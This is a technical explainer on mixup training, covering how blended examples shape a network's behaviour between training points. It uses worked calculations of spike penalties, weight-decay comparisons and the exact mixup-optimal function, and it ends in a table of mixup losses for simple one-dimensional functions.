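# Mixup: how training on blended examples changes a network between its training points and limits memorisation

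## What mixup is and the problem it was meant to solve

Mixup is a method of training neural networks on blends of examples. Where ordinary training gives the network a photograph of a cat with the label "cat", mixup gives it a weighted average of two photographs, perhaps 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog, and averages the labels in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *mixup* because large networks can memorise their training data and can change their answers when an input is altered too slightly for a person to notice. They argued that blended examples would make a network behave linearly between its training points, which would leave it less room to memorise. Many image-training recipes now include mixup, though it is less settled whether that argument explains its benefits.

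### Ordinary training and the gaps it leaves

Supervised training starts from n examples, each an input x with a label y. CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout the mixup literature, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The label y is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the right class and 0 everywhere else, called a one-hot label. The network is a function f with many adjustable weights. For each input, it outputs a probability for every class.

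A loss function ℓ measures how far the output lies from the label. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, −Σ y_c log p_c, where the sum runs over the classes c and p_c is the network's probability for class c. With a one-hot label only one term survives, minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. That is close to 0 when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the network becomes confident and wrong. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the average loss on the examples:

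R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a network to have a low average loss on its training set. The goal is a low average loss on every input the network will ever meet, but nobody can compute that, so ERM uses the training-set average instead.

The formula uses only the values of f at the training inputs, f(x₁) to f(xₙ). Two functions that agree at those inputs therefore have the same empirical risk, however much they differ elsewhere. Even 50,000 points are very few in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Regularisation steers training towards some of these functions over others. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as mirror images.

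In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much a network can do with that freedom by replacing every training label with a random one. The images then carried no information about the labels, so only memorisation could lower the loss. An Inception network (a standard image classifier of the time) still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, but scored 9.8 per cent on test images, which is chance level. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and a thousand classes, a larger version fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. The standard regularisers did little to stop this. The CIFAR-10 network still fitted every label with weight decay and 99.9 per cent of them with random cropping, although one older architecture, AlexNet, failed to converge with weight decay.

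To study what such networks do away from the training data, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a convolutional network on the same random labels, each from a different random starting point. The copies came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident while disagreeing more with one another. So the labels fixed the function at the training points, and the starting weights determined it elsewhere. With true labels, though, disagreement stayed low on unseen images too. ERM constrains the function only at the training points in both cases, so something else, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the regularity of real data, must narrow the choice when there is a pattern to learn.

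### Networks made of straight pieces

The easiest way to see the freedom is to draw it, and for the most common kind of network the drawing consists of straight lines. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0): flat for negative z, slope 1 for positive z, with a kink at 0. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with ReLUs. A weighted sum of piecewise-linear functions is again piecewise linear, and passing one through a ReLU only adds kinks where it crosses zero. It follows that the whole network is a continuous piecewise-linear function of its input. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this argument, and also the converse, that some ReLU network computes any given function of this type. (In a classifier this holds for the raw scores, or logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities and bends the lines.)

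In one dimension *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives an explicit recipe, with one ReLU per kink, weighted by the change of slope there. Take

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

Its slope is 0 up to x = 0, then 1, then −1 from x = 1, then 0 again from x = 2. The graph is a broad triangle of height 1. Now take

h(x) = 10 ReLU(x − 0.9) − 20 ReLU(x − 1) + 10 ReLU(x − 1.1).

This is also a triangle of height 1, but it is a spike that rises from 0 at x = 0.9 and returns to 0 at x = 1.1. Suppose the training set has three points, at x = 0, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1 and 0. Both functions pass through all three points and have zero loss, so ERM gives no reason to prefer either. But at x = 0.5, g gives 0.5 and h gives 0. If the label at x = 1 is a mistake, h is a pure case of memorisation, because it fits the bad label and leaves predictions almost everywhere around it unchanged.

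Large networks have plenty of kinks for building such functions. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that a randomly initialised ReLU network with one input has, on average, about one kink per neuron when its layers are wide. The construction also works in higher dimensions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used it to prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. They chose a direction along which no two inputs share a position, ordered the inputs along it, and put one kink just before each. The first input then lies beyond one kink, the second beyond two, and so on. The slope after the first kink is set to fit the first label, then the change of slope at the second kink is set to fit the second label, and so on, with each choice leaving the earlier fits intact. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights,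 and the Inception network in their experiments had 1.6 million.

### From points to neighbourhoods

One response is to train on more than the observed points. *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, 2000) described ERM as relying on a crude guess about where data come from, which puts all the probability on the n observed inputs. It proposed replacing each input with a distribution over nearby points, called its vicinity, and minimising the average loss over these distributions.

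With a Gaussian cloud this amounts to adding random noise to each input and keeping its label. For a linear function w·x + b under squared error one can work out the effect by hand. Noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction turns the loss at a training point into

(w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + σ²‖w‖²,

because the cross term averages to zero. The extra term is a penalty on large weights, and the result is ridge regression, a much older method. Spreading out the data and penalising the function turn out to be the same thing here. For non-linear functions, a Taylor expansion gives penalties on the derivatives of f instead, and later analysts of mixup took the same route.

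Ordinary data augmentation also fits this scheme, with shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of an example forming its vicinity. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues objected that someone has to know which changes are harmless for the data at hand. Mirroring is safe for pictures of cats, for example, but it turns a "b" into a "d". They also objected that every copy keeps the label of its original, so the method provides no targets for the region between a cat and a dog.

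### The definition

Mixup builds its vicinity out of the other training examples. Draw two examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) at random, draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and form

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The mixup loss is the average of ℓ(f(x̃), ỹ) over all pairs of training examples and over λ. As λ goes from 1 to 0, the input x̃ moves in a straight line from one training input to the other, and the target ỹ moves in a straight line between their labels.

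Suppose each image has only three grey pixels. A cat has the values (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and a dog (0.1, 0.6, 0.8), and the classes are cat, dog and ship. With λ = 0.7, the mixed input is (0.66, 0.32, 0.52) and the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The cross-entropy becomes −0.7 log p_cat − 0.3 log p_dog. Its minimum is about 0.61, reached when the network predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). A network that gives the cat 98 per cent and the dog 1 per cent has a loss of about 1.40, so the loss penalises confidence on a blend. Because even a perfect answer has a loss above zero, a mixup training loss is not comparable with an ordinary one.

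Mixup adds a few lines of code to the training loop. For each batch of examples (128 in the CIFAR experiments), the loop makes a shuffled copy and draws a single λ. It uses that λ to blend each example with its partner in the copy, and blends their labels the same way. It then computes the loss on the blends and adjusts the weights. Occasionally the shuffle pairs an example with itself, which leaves it unchanged. CIFAR-10 allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, each with a continuous range of λ, so the network hardly ever receives the same blend twice. At test time, it receives unmixed images.

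How strong the blending is depends on the distribution of λ. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used the Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to [λ(1 − λ)]^(α−1). It is symmetric about one half, and the single number α sets its shape:

- At α = 0.2 the density piles up at both ends. In about two thirds of draws one example makes up at least 90 per cent of the blend, and in about two fifths at least 99 per cent. Most mixed examples are then originals with a faint ghost of something else.
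- At α = 1 every value of λ is equally likely. This was the setting for the main CIFAR experiments.
- At α = 32 the draws cluster around one half, about 95 per cent of them between 0.38 and 0.62, and the network almost never gets anything close to an original image.

As α shrinks towards 0, the blends turn back into the original examples and mixup becomes ERM. On ImageNet, the researchers found that mixup improved performance when α was between 0.1 and 0.4, but that large values caused underfitting. They used values such as 8 and 32 only for training sets with deliberately corrupted labels.

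### Where mixup is in use

Mixup is still used mainly for image classification. All eight ImageNet recipes that Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list from the model library timm include mixup, and seven also include CutMix, a related method that pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels by area. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still gives 0.1 to 0.4 as the usual range for α, but the fine-tuning recipe in *Masked Swingers* (2026) goes up to 0.8. Mixup's benefit varies between models. Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026), in *TreemapMix*, compared it with augmentations that alter one image at a time, on four vision transformers. Mixup gave lower ImageNet accuracy on the smallest (76.2 against 77.9 per cent) and higher accuracy on the largest (80.8 against 80.3). The optimiser also matters. When Southworth, Jiang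 and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Vision Transformers*, removed mixup, CutMix and label smoothing together, accuracy on a plant dataset rose from 63.6 to 71.0 per cent with the optimiser AdamW and fell from 80.4 to 76.2 with Muon.

Audio training methods often blend the inputs without blending the labels in proportion. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's model of animal sounds, which was trained on mixtures of up to five recordings. Every species present got equal weight in the target, because even a quiet call shows that the species is there. The target therefore no longer follows a straight line between the original labels, so the argument that mixup teaches a network to behave linearly between examples does not apply to this version. Words cannot be averaged as pixels can, so mixup for language blends a model's internal representations,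 and *The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its use there as largely limited to classification. As an exception, *SFTMix* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a mixup term to the ordinary loss in instruction tuning and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the benchmark MT-Bench from 4.36 to 4.58. For pretraining on scarce text, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used augmentations that corrupt tokens, reorder them or have the model predict further ahead.

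### The claim about linearity

Why should any of this help? Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argued that mixup encourages linear behaviour between training examples, and that this "reduces the amount of undesirable oscillations when predicting outside the training examples". They added an appeal to Occam's razor, a straight line being about the simplest thing a function can do. The toy functions above show the intuition. On the segment from x = 0 to x = 1 the labels run from 0 to 1, so the mixup target at x = 0.5 is 0.5. The broad triangle g meets it exactly, the spike h misses by 0.5, and the loss now separates two functions that ERM could not tell apart. (The pair at x = 0 and x = 2 makes trouble for both, since its target at x = 1 is 0.)

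Mixup reduced test error on image classification. On CIFAR-10 the error of a ResNet-18 fell from 5.6 to 4.2 per cent, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, from 25.6 to 21.1. On ImageNet the error of a ResNet-50 fell from 23.6 to 22.1 per cent after long training, though a shorter run lowered it by only 0.2 points. The error of a small network for spoken commands rose from 10.3 to 11.3 per cent at α = 0.2. The same researchers also reported that mixup networks fitted far fewer corrupted labels, and that the alternatives they tried, such as blending inputs without blending labels, did less well.

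None of these numbers measures linearity. The closest thing to direct evidence in the 2017 work is a comparison of two CIFAR-10 networks at points between random pairs of training images. The mixup network less often predicted a class belonging to neither image, and its output changed less steeply with the input. But mixup trains on those points, so the comparison shows only that the training had the intended effect there. It doesn't show whether the network is close to linear, whether it behaves better anywhere else, or whether either of these accounts for the gain in accuracy or the resistance to bad labels.

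It is therefore safer to treat the claim as a hypothesis with testable consequences. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, lists mixup as a heuristic idea with observable signatures: logits that vary roughly linearly with λ along the path between two examples, smoother gradients between samples, and less memorisation when labels are noisy. The logit test is only approximate, because mixup's targets are linear in the probabilities. A probability of λ for one class and 1 − λ for the other corresponds to a logit difference of log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is nearly straight around λ = 0.5 but diverges at both ends. A classifier that matched its mixup targets perfectly would therefore fail a strict test of linear logits near the training points.

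## What the mixup loss charges for a spike between two training points

If a function fits two training points exactly, its ERM loss on them is zero whatever its values between them, but its mixup loss also depends on those intermediate values. With squared loss, the mixup loss on the pair is the average squared distance between the function and the chord, the straight line joining the two labels. We can therefore calculate exactly how much a spike adds to the loss. This amount shrinks with the spike's width, so mixup does very little to prevent narrow spikes, and excluding them requires a penalty on slopes or weights.

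### Distance from the chord

For two training points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), the network's output along the segment from xⱼ (λ = 0) to xᵢ (λ = 1) is F(λ) = f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ). We assume this output is a single number to keep the algebra short. The mixup target at λ is the chord c(λ) = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ, and the gap between output and target is D(λ) = F(λ) − c(λ). The mixup loss on the pair is the average of D(λ)² over the distribution of λ.

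If f fits both endpoints, D is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1. A ReLU network is piecewise linear along the segment, and subtracting a straight line leaves every kink where it was. D is therefore a chain of straight pieces that starts and ends at zero, and its kinks alone determine it.

Take the simplest chain, with one kink at position s where the slope changes by a. To come back to zero at the far end, D must have slope −a(1 − s) before the kink and as after it. That makes a tent with its corner at s, and its value at λ is −a · min(λ, s)(1 − max(λ, s)). With several kinks the tents add up:

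D(λ) = −Σₖ aₖ min(λ, sₖ)(1 − max(λ, sₖ)).

The minus sign appears because an upward bend puts the function below its chord. Each kink contributes in proportion to its change of slope, and for the same change, a kink in the middle of the segment contributes more than one near an end. The tent's height at its corner is s(1 − s) times the change of slope, so the factor is a quarter at s = 0.5 and about a hundredth at s = 0.01. If λ is uniform, a lone kink with change of slope a adds a²s²(1 − s)²/3 to the expected loss, or a²/48 at the midpoint.

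The penalties for several kinks don't add up, however, because the loss sums the kinks' contributions before squaring the total. A spike consists of kinks of opposite sign that lie close together, so their contributions nearly cancel everywhere except in the small stretch between them.

### The price of a spike

Suppose the two points have the same label, so the chord is flat, and are a distance of 1 apart. Let f follow the chord except for a triangular spike of height h and half-width w. The slope of f goes from 0 to h/w, then to −h/w at the peak, and back to 0, so the three slope changes are h/w, −2h/w and h/w.

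With λ uniform, the mixup cost is the area under the squared spike:

2 ∫₀ʷ (hu/w)² du = 2h²w/3.

Two other measures of the same spike are useful for comparison. The integrated squared slope is 2w · (h/w)² = 2h²/w, and the total slope change, adding the three kinks without their signs, is 4h/w. For a spike of height 1:

| Half-width w | Mixup cost | Integrated squared slope | Total slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
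| 0.1 | 0.067 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0067 | 200 | 400 |

Making the spike ten times narrower divides the mixup penalty by ten and multiplies the other two by ten. As the width w goes to zero, the mixup penalty approaches zero and the other two grow without limit.

The kink formula shows why a narrow spike adds little to the mixup loss. If the wider spike is centred at 0.5, its slope changes are 10, −20 and 10 at positions 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The middle kink alone would make a tent of height 5 and add 8.3 to the loss. But outside the spike the three tents cancel. At λ = 0.2, for example, they contribute −1.2, +2.0 and −0.8, which sum to zero. At the peak they contribute −2, +5 and −2, which sum to 1. The spike therefore adds to the loss only across its own narrow width.

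Any loss that compares only the output with the target behaves like squared loss here, because narrowing a spike reduces how much of the segment it covers without changing its range of values. With cross-entropy, if the probability of the right class falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and climbs back the same way, the average loss is 2w, which is 0.2 for the wider spike and 0.02 for the narrower one.

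A narrow spike adds to the loss roughly 2h²w/3 times the density of λ at the spike's position, so the distribution of λ changes only the multiplier. At the midpoint, that density is about 0.32 when α = 0.2 and about 6.4 when α = 32. The stronger blending at α = 32 therefore makes the penalty for a midpoint spike about twenty times as large, but it almost removes the penalty for a spike a quarter of the way along, where the density is below 0.001.

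In practice the penalty is even smaller, because training blends only a small fraction of the possible pairs. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, 200 passes through the training set produced about 10 million blends, so any particular pair had less than a one per cent chance of being blended. Blends will therefore almost never land on a spike that crosses only one segment. For mixup to flatten a spike, the spike has to cross many segments, or the network has to be built so that flattening one stretch also flattens others.

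If the true function follows the chord and test inputs fall evenly along the segment, a spike adds 2h²w/3 to the test loss, the same amount it adds to the mixup loss. By that measure, mixup penalises the spike by the right amount, and a very narrow spike does almost no harm. But it can still hold a memorised label, and it can still change the network's answer for an input that someone has moved only slightly.

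Such spikes can be the best way to fit noisy labels. *Mind the spikes* (2023) describes "spiky-smooth" functions, which follow a smooth curve except for narrow spikes that reach the noisy points. With suitably designed kernels or activation functions, fitting every noisy label this way does no harm, even when the inputs have few dimensions. The paper also proves that, in kernel regression, a method that overfits can converge to the right answer only if its fitted functions have large derivatives. A penalty on derivatives therefore discourages this harmless kind of memorisation, whereas mixup barely affects it.

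The mixup loss also penalises abrupt transitions between classes, which matters for interpreting the experiments. Suppose the two points have labels 0 and 1, and f is a confident classifier that stays at 0 for the first half of the segment and jumps to 1 at the midpoint. This function has no spike, but it is far from its chord nearly everywhere, and its mixup loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A spike of height 1 would have to cover a quarter of a segment to produce the same loss. Since nine out of ten random pairs in CIFAR-10 have different labels, a large part of what mixup penalises in an ordinary classifier must be abrupt, confident transitions between classes. A network can therefore get much closer to its chords while keeping all its spikes.

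### How slope and weight penalties exclude narrow spikes

Suppose the training loss contains the mixup cost plus μ times the integrated squared slope. A spike of height h then costs

2h²w/3 + 2μh²/w.

The first term makes wide spikes expensive and the second makes narrow ones expensive. The cheapest half-width is √(3μ), where the total is 4h²√(μ/3). With μ = 0.001, that is a half-width of 0.055 and a cost of 0.073 for h = 1, so no spike of that height can be cheaper. (Later analysts used Taylor expansions to rewrite mixup itself as a penalty on derivatives. Those are approximations, since the exact cost contains no term that grows as a spike narrows.)

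Few training recipes penalise slopes directly, but most use weight decay. In one dimension weight decay turns out to be a penalty on slope changes. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved this for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many units as needed. They measured the size of a network by half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the biases, and asked how small that can be for a given function f. The answer is

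max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

For a piecewise-linear function, the integral is the total slope change. The second quantity matters for functions that still slope far out on both sides. It is zero for a spike on a flat background, so the smallest possible weight penalty for the spike is exactly 4h/w.

A single unit, v · ReLU(ux + b), shows why. It makes one kink, where the slope changes by |v||u|. Doubling u and b while halving v leaves the function unchanged, so many choices of weights give the same kink. They differ in their weight penalty, ½(v² + u²), which is never less than |v||u| and equals it when the two weights have the same size. A kink of size 10 therefore has a penalty of at least 10, reached when both weights have size √10. Adding these minimum penalties over all the kinks gives the total slope change. The result depends on leaving the biases out of the penalty, because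 they only set where the kinks lie.

The two functions in the earlier example, the broad triangle and the spike through the points at x = 0, 1 and 2, have total slope changes of 4 and 40, so ERM with weight decay penalises the spike ten times as much. Savarese and colleagues proved that, among all functions that pass through a set of points in one dimension, the one that joins neighbours by straight lines has the lowest possible weight penalty. In this simple setting, then, ordinary training with a little weight decay already allows linear behaviour between neighbouring training points without mixup. The original CIFAR experiments used a weight decay of 0.0001 both with and without mixup, so the baseline already had some of this protection.

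The straight-line solution often ties with others on weight cost. For example, four training points at x = 0, 0.1, 1.1 and 1.2 might have labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 10, 0 and −10, a total change of 20. A second function could continue the first line past x = 0.1 to a height of 6 at x = 0.6, then descend at slope −10 through the point at x = 1.1 to the last point. Its slope changes directly from 10 to −10, which is also a total change of 20. The two functions therefore have the same weight cost, although the second peaks five units above the chord between the middle points.

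Savarese and colleagues saw milder ties of this kind in practice. They fitted networks of 20 and 100 units to the same ten points with a weight penalty of 0.00001, and both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, with visibly different curves. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that the consequences can be serious when labels are noisy. It considers the smallest-norm network that fits a set of labels that are pure Gaussian noise around zero. As the number of points grows, the probability that this network's expected squared error exceeds any fixed bound tends to 1. The proof uses groups of four points much like the ones above, where the fitted function spikes between the middle two. The spike's height is proportional to the gap between those two points divided by the larger of the gaps on either side.

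Here mixup does help. The peak in the four-point example has h = 5 and w = 0.5, so on the pair at x = 0.1 and x = 1.1 it has a mixup cost of 8.3, against zero for the straight line. A weight penalty excludes narrow spikes but can leave broad ones in place, and broad ones are what mixup penalises most. (With only one input, of course, mixup also blends pairs that are not neighbours, and their chords can conflict, most obviously when a wrongly labelled point lies in between.)

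The link between weights and shape still holds with more inputs, but it is more complicated. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) characterises the required norm for d inputs, using integrals of the function over flat slices of the space and d + 1 derivatives where the one-dimensional formula has two. Shrinking a bump to a fraction w of its width in every direction replaces each unit ReLU(u·x − b) by ReLU(u·x/w − b), which equals (1/w) ReLU(u·x − wb). The same bump at a tenth of the width therefore needs ten times the norm, whatever the number of dimensions.

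### What happens between training points in real networks

This analysis covers only what the loss rewards. Measurements are needed to determine whether trained networks have spikes between their training points and whether mixup removes them.

In their CIFAR-10 comparison, Zhang and colleagues plotted two averages against λ, and mixup lowered both. One was the share of "misses" (predictions of a class that belongs to neither image), and the other was the norm of the gradient, which measures steepness. A spike towards a third class causes misses only at the values of λ it covers, so narrowing the spike reduces the miss rate, just as it reduces the mixup loss. Narrowing it doesn't reduce the average slope, because the output still has to climb by the spike's height h and come back down, which adds 2h to the average absolute slope along a segment of length 1. The lower gradient norms are therefore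 better evidence than the lower miss rate that mixup reduced oscillations of every width. But the gradient also includes directions that lead away from the segment, and its norm falls whenever the outputs become smaller overall. For example, halving every output would halve every gradient without changing any predicted class.

A newer count avoids that problem of scale. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved between two random training images in 200 steps along a straight line and counted the stretches with a constant predicted class. If a classifier's output changed linearly between the images, there would be two stretches for images of different classes and one for images of the same class, an average of 1.9 on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 had about 3.3 at the end of training, averaged over many settings, so a typical segment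 contained extra stretches. Mixup lowered the count and improved generalisation.

Larger learning rates, smaller batches, and random cropping with flipping also lowered the region count, so a low count is clearly not unique to mixup. For learning rates, Li and colleagues have a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks. Extra regions along a segment require extra kinks, which require active units, and active units make the loss surface more sharply curved. Assuming that gradient descent settles where the curvature is about as large as its step size permits, larger steps mean fewer regions. The theorem's bound grows with the number of training points, so it is a poor guide to the actual count in a large dataset.

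The same work includes a check of its counting method that also gives evidence about narrow spikes. The average number of regions per segment was 2.74 with 50 points per segment, and 2.78 with either 200 or 500. If many segments had spikes narrower than a fiftieth of their length, and tall enough to change the predicted class, the finer grids should have found many more regions. Each such spike adds two regions, so the increase of 0.04 corresponds to roughly one spike in every fifty segments. The spikes that mixup would hardly penalise therefore seem to be rare along these segments to begin with, at least in networks that learned from correct labels. The count could easily miss a spike around a single mislabelled image, because in 3,072 dimensions a segment between two other images will usually pass nowhere near it.

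*Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* (LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues, 2019) measures a network's roughness by how much its slope at an image differs from its slopes at points a small step away. In one dimension, the simplest version of this measure is the total slope change. Nobody seems to have applied it to mixup, but the paper compares training with and without small shifts and mirror images. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this augmentation cut the roughness at test images from 0.50 to 0.12 and raised accuracy from 84.9 to 91.0 per cent, while the gradient norm hardly changed (105.4 to 107.8). A plain convolutional network also gained accuracy (87.4 to 91.7 per cent), but its roughness did not fall and its gradient norm rose.

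So steepness and roughness don't always change together, and the fall in gradient norms that Zhang and colleagues saw doesn't establish that mixup networks have fewer or smaller kinks. LeJeune and colleagues also trained networks with an explicit penalty on roughness. Roughness fell as intended, but test accuracy did not generally improve, and heavier penalties lowered it. These results suggest that a smoother function between data points isn't necessarily a better one.

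The most direct test is to measure the distance from the chord. *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?* (Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2022) did this for each layer of a Wide ResNet, comparing the layer's output on a blend of two test images with the same blend of its outputs on the originals. In CIFAR-10 networks trained on 250 labelled images, mixup made the first layer and the logits more linear than ERM did, but made layers in the middle less linear. The change in the logits was in the direction that Zhang and colleagues predicted, and it appeared on images outside the training set.

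Chaudhry and colleagues rescaled every output to length 1 before comparing outputs, so that scores would be comparable across layers of different sizes. But the average of two vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they point the same way. A perfectly linear layer that gave two images equally long outputs at right angles would still score 0.29 at λ = 0.5. Some of the extra non-linearity in the middle layers could therefore come from mixup spreading the representations of different images further apart. *SMILE* (2021) offers a little independent support for the middle-layer result. Its plots of deep features cover only four pairs of images, at five values of λ between 0.6 and 1, but they show that fine-tuning with mixup sometimes destroyed a nearly straight path that the pretrained network already had.

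Diaz-Rodriguez proposed plotting logits against λ, but that plot seems not to exist yet for a mixup network and an otherwise identical ERM network. He credits the test to Zhang and colleagues, whose curves on real images show misses and gradient norms instead. Chaudhry and colleagues had such a pair of networks but reported one number per layer at each stage of training, with no curve over λ.

The closest measurement is in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a network's probabilities on a blend are from the blend of its probabilities on the two originals. For a network that fits its labels perfectly, this divergence is the part of the cross-entropy mixup loss that better predictions could remove, so it corresponds to D(λ)² in the squared loss. The paper plots it against λ on the CIFAR-100 training set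 for four large networks trained without mixup. All four curves were zero at the ends and highest near λ = 0.5, with peaks between 3.1 and 4.7.

These are large values. If a network is certain about two images from different classes, a divergence of 4.7 at the midpoint means that the geometric mean of the two classes' probabilities there is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on the chord. But an abrupt switch from one class to the other would also produce a curve that peaks in the middle, so this shape is not evidence of spikes.

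Medina and colleagues then trained small networks to imitate the large ones on blended images. The small networks were closer to linear at every λ, by 0.3 to 0.8 at the peak, but were still a long way from the chord. The researchers attribute the gain to training on blends. On CIFAR-100, however, the small networks learned from the large networks' outputs on the blends, which were far from linear, and had no blended labels. The small networks also had a different architecture, which could account for some of the difference. Separating the two effects would require the same curve for a small network that had imitated the large one on unmixed images, but Medina and colleagues compared each small network only with its teacher.

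## The function that minimises the mixup loss exactly

The loss that a spike adds is easy to calculate on a single segment, because the mixup target there is one straight line. With more training points, several segments can pass through the same input and have different targets there. The function with the lowest mixup loss outputs the average of those targets. For points on a line, this average can be calculated with a few fractions, and it depends heavily on α. If α is below 1, the function approaches each training label as the input approaches the training point. If α is 1 or more, a label that differs from those around it can make up less than half of the average at every input around its point, however close.

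### One average for each input

Suppose the model is unrestricted, meaning that its output at one input doesn't limit its output at any other. Minimising the mixup loss is then a separate problem for each input x. Many blends with different labels may land at x, and the model must give them all the same output. With squared loss, the best output is the mean of those labels. With cross-entropy, the expected loss at x is −Σ m_c log p_c, where m_c is the mean blended label for class c and p_c is the model's predicted probability for that class. This is lowest when p_c = m_c for every class, so both losses give the same mixup-optimal function, f*.

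A blend of two different points has zero probability of landing exactly at a given x, so Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, define the function at x using a small ball of radius ε around it. They find the constant output with the lowest loss on all blends inside the ball, which is the average label of those blends, and then let ε shrink to zero. They prove that the resulting function has a mixup loss at least as low as that of any continuous function.

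For a finite training set, the average is a weighted sum over the segments through x. Let p be the density of λ. A segment of length L that passes through x at mixing weight λ has a density of blends there of p(λ)/L, since a longer segment spreads the same number of blends more thinly. So away from the training points

f*(x) = Σ (p(λ)/L) · (λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ) / Σ p(λ)/L,

where both sums run over all segments through x. Where no segment passes, the mixup loss puts no constraint on the function.

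Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, derived a one-dimensional version for uniform λ. They correctly concluded that f* is a straight line between neighbouring training points, but they gave every segment the same weight and left out the factor 1/L, so their formula gives the wrong slopes whenever the segments differ in length. They also stated that f* is continuous everywhere, which is not true in general.

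If only one segment passes through each input, the sum has a single term and f* lies on the chord everywhere. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculated the cross-entropy loss for this ideal case in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*. With uniform λ and C equally common classes, the loss is (C − 1)/(2C), or 0.45 for ten classes. A model reaches it only if its output equals the blended label at every mixed example, and no function can match every label if two segments with different targets meet.

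Chidambaram and colleagues use four points in the plane to show that such a meeting can make f* discontinuous. Class 1 has the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), and class 2 has (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The segment within class 1 is vertical, the segment within class 2 is horizontal, and they cross at the origin. The probability f* gives class 1 is the average, one half, at the origin, but 1 on the rest of the vertical segment and 0 on the rest of the horizontal one. A ReLU network of any size is continuous, so it can't equal this function. ERM never has this problem on a finite set of distinct inputs, because some continuous function always fits all the labels.

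### Three points on a line

The training set from the first section, with points at x = 0, 1 and 2 and labels 0, 1 and 0, already has conflicting segments. Take α = 1, so λ is uniform. Two segments pass through any x between 0 and 1:

- The segment from 0 to 1 has length 1, so its weight is 1, and its target at x is x.
- The segment from 0 to 2 has length 2, so its weight is 1/2, and its target is 0 throughout.

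The weighted average is x/(1 + 1/2) = 2x/3. The right half is the mirror image, 2(2 − x)/3. From either side, f* approaches 2/3 at the middle point, although the label there is 1. (With equal weights for both segments, the formula of Baena and colleagues would give x/2 instead.)

At x = 1 itself, f* jumps to 1. One of the nine ordered pairs is the middle point with itself, which always lands exactly at x = 1 with label 1, while the other pairs land exactly there with probability zero. The graph of f* is therefore a triangle of height 2/3 with one isolated point above its peak. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any finite set of distinct inputs and any continuous distribution of λ, f* fits every training label. In this strict sense, mixup never stops an unrestricted model from memorising a label, though it can shrink the region where the model outputs that label to a single point.

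A continuous function can approach f* by putting a narrow spike on top of the triangle. The spike has height 1/3 and some half-width w. It removes the squared loss on the self-pair, which was (1/9)(1/3)², and it adds (2w/9)(1/3)² on the other blends. The saving exceeds the cost whenever w is below one half, and it grows as the spike narrows. So here mixup does more than tolerate narrow spikes, as it did on a single segment: its loss falls when the function has one. The squared mixup losses of a few functions show how this compares with the choice between a broad triangle and a bare spike:

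| Function | Mixup loss |
|---|---|
| Spike of height 1 and half-width 0.1, zero elsewhere | 0.127 |
| Broad triangle of height 1 | 0.074 |
| Broad triangle of height 0.78 | 0.058 |
| Broad triangle of height 2/3 with an ever narrower spike up to 1 | approaches 0.049 |

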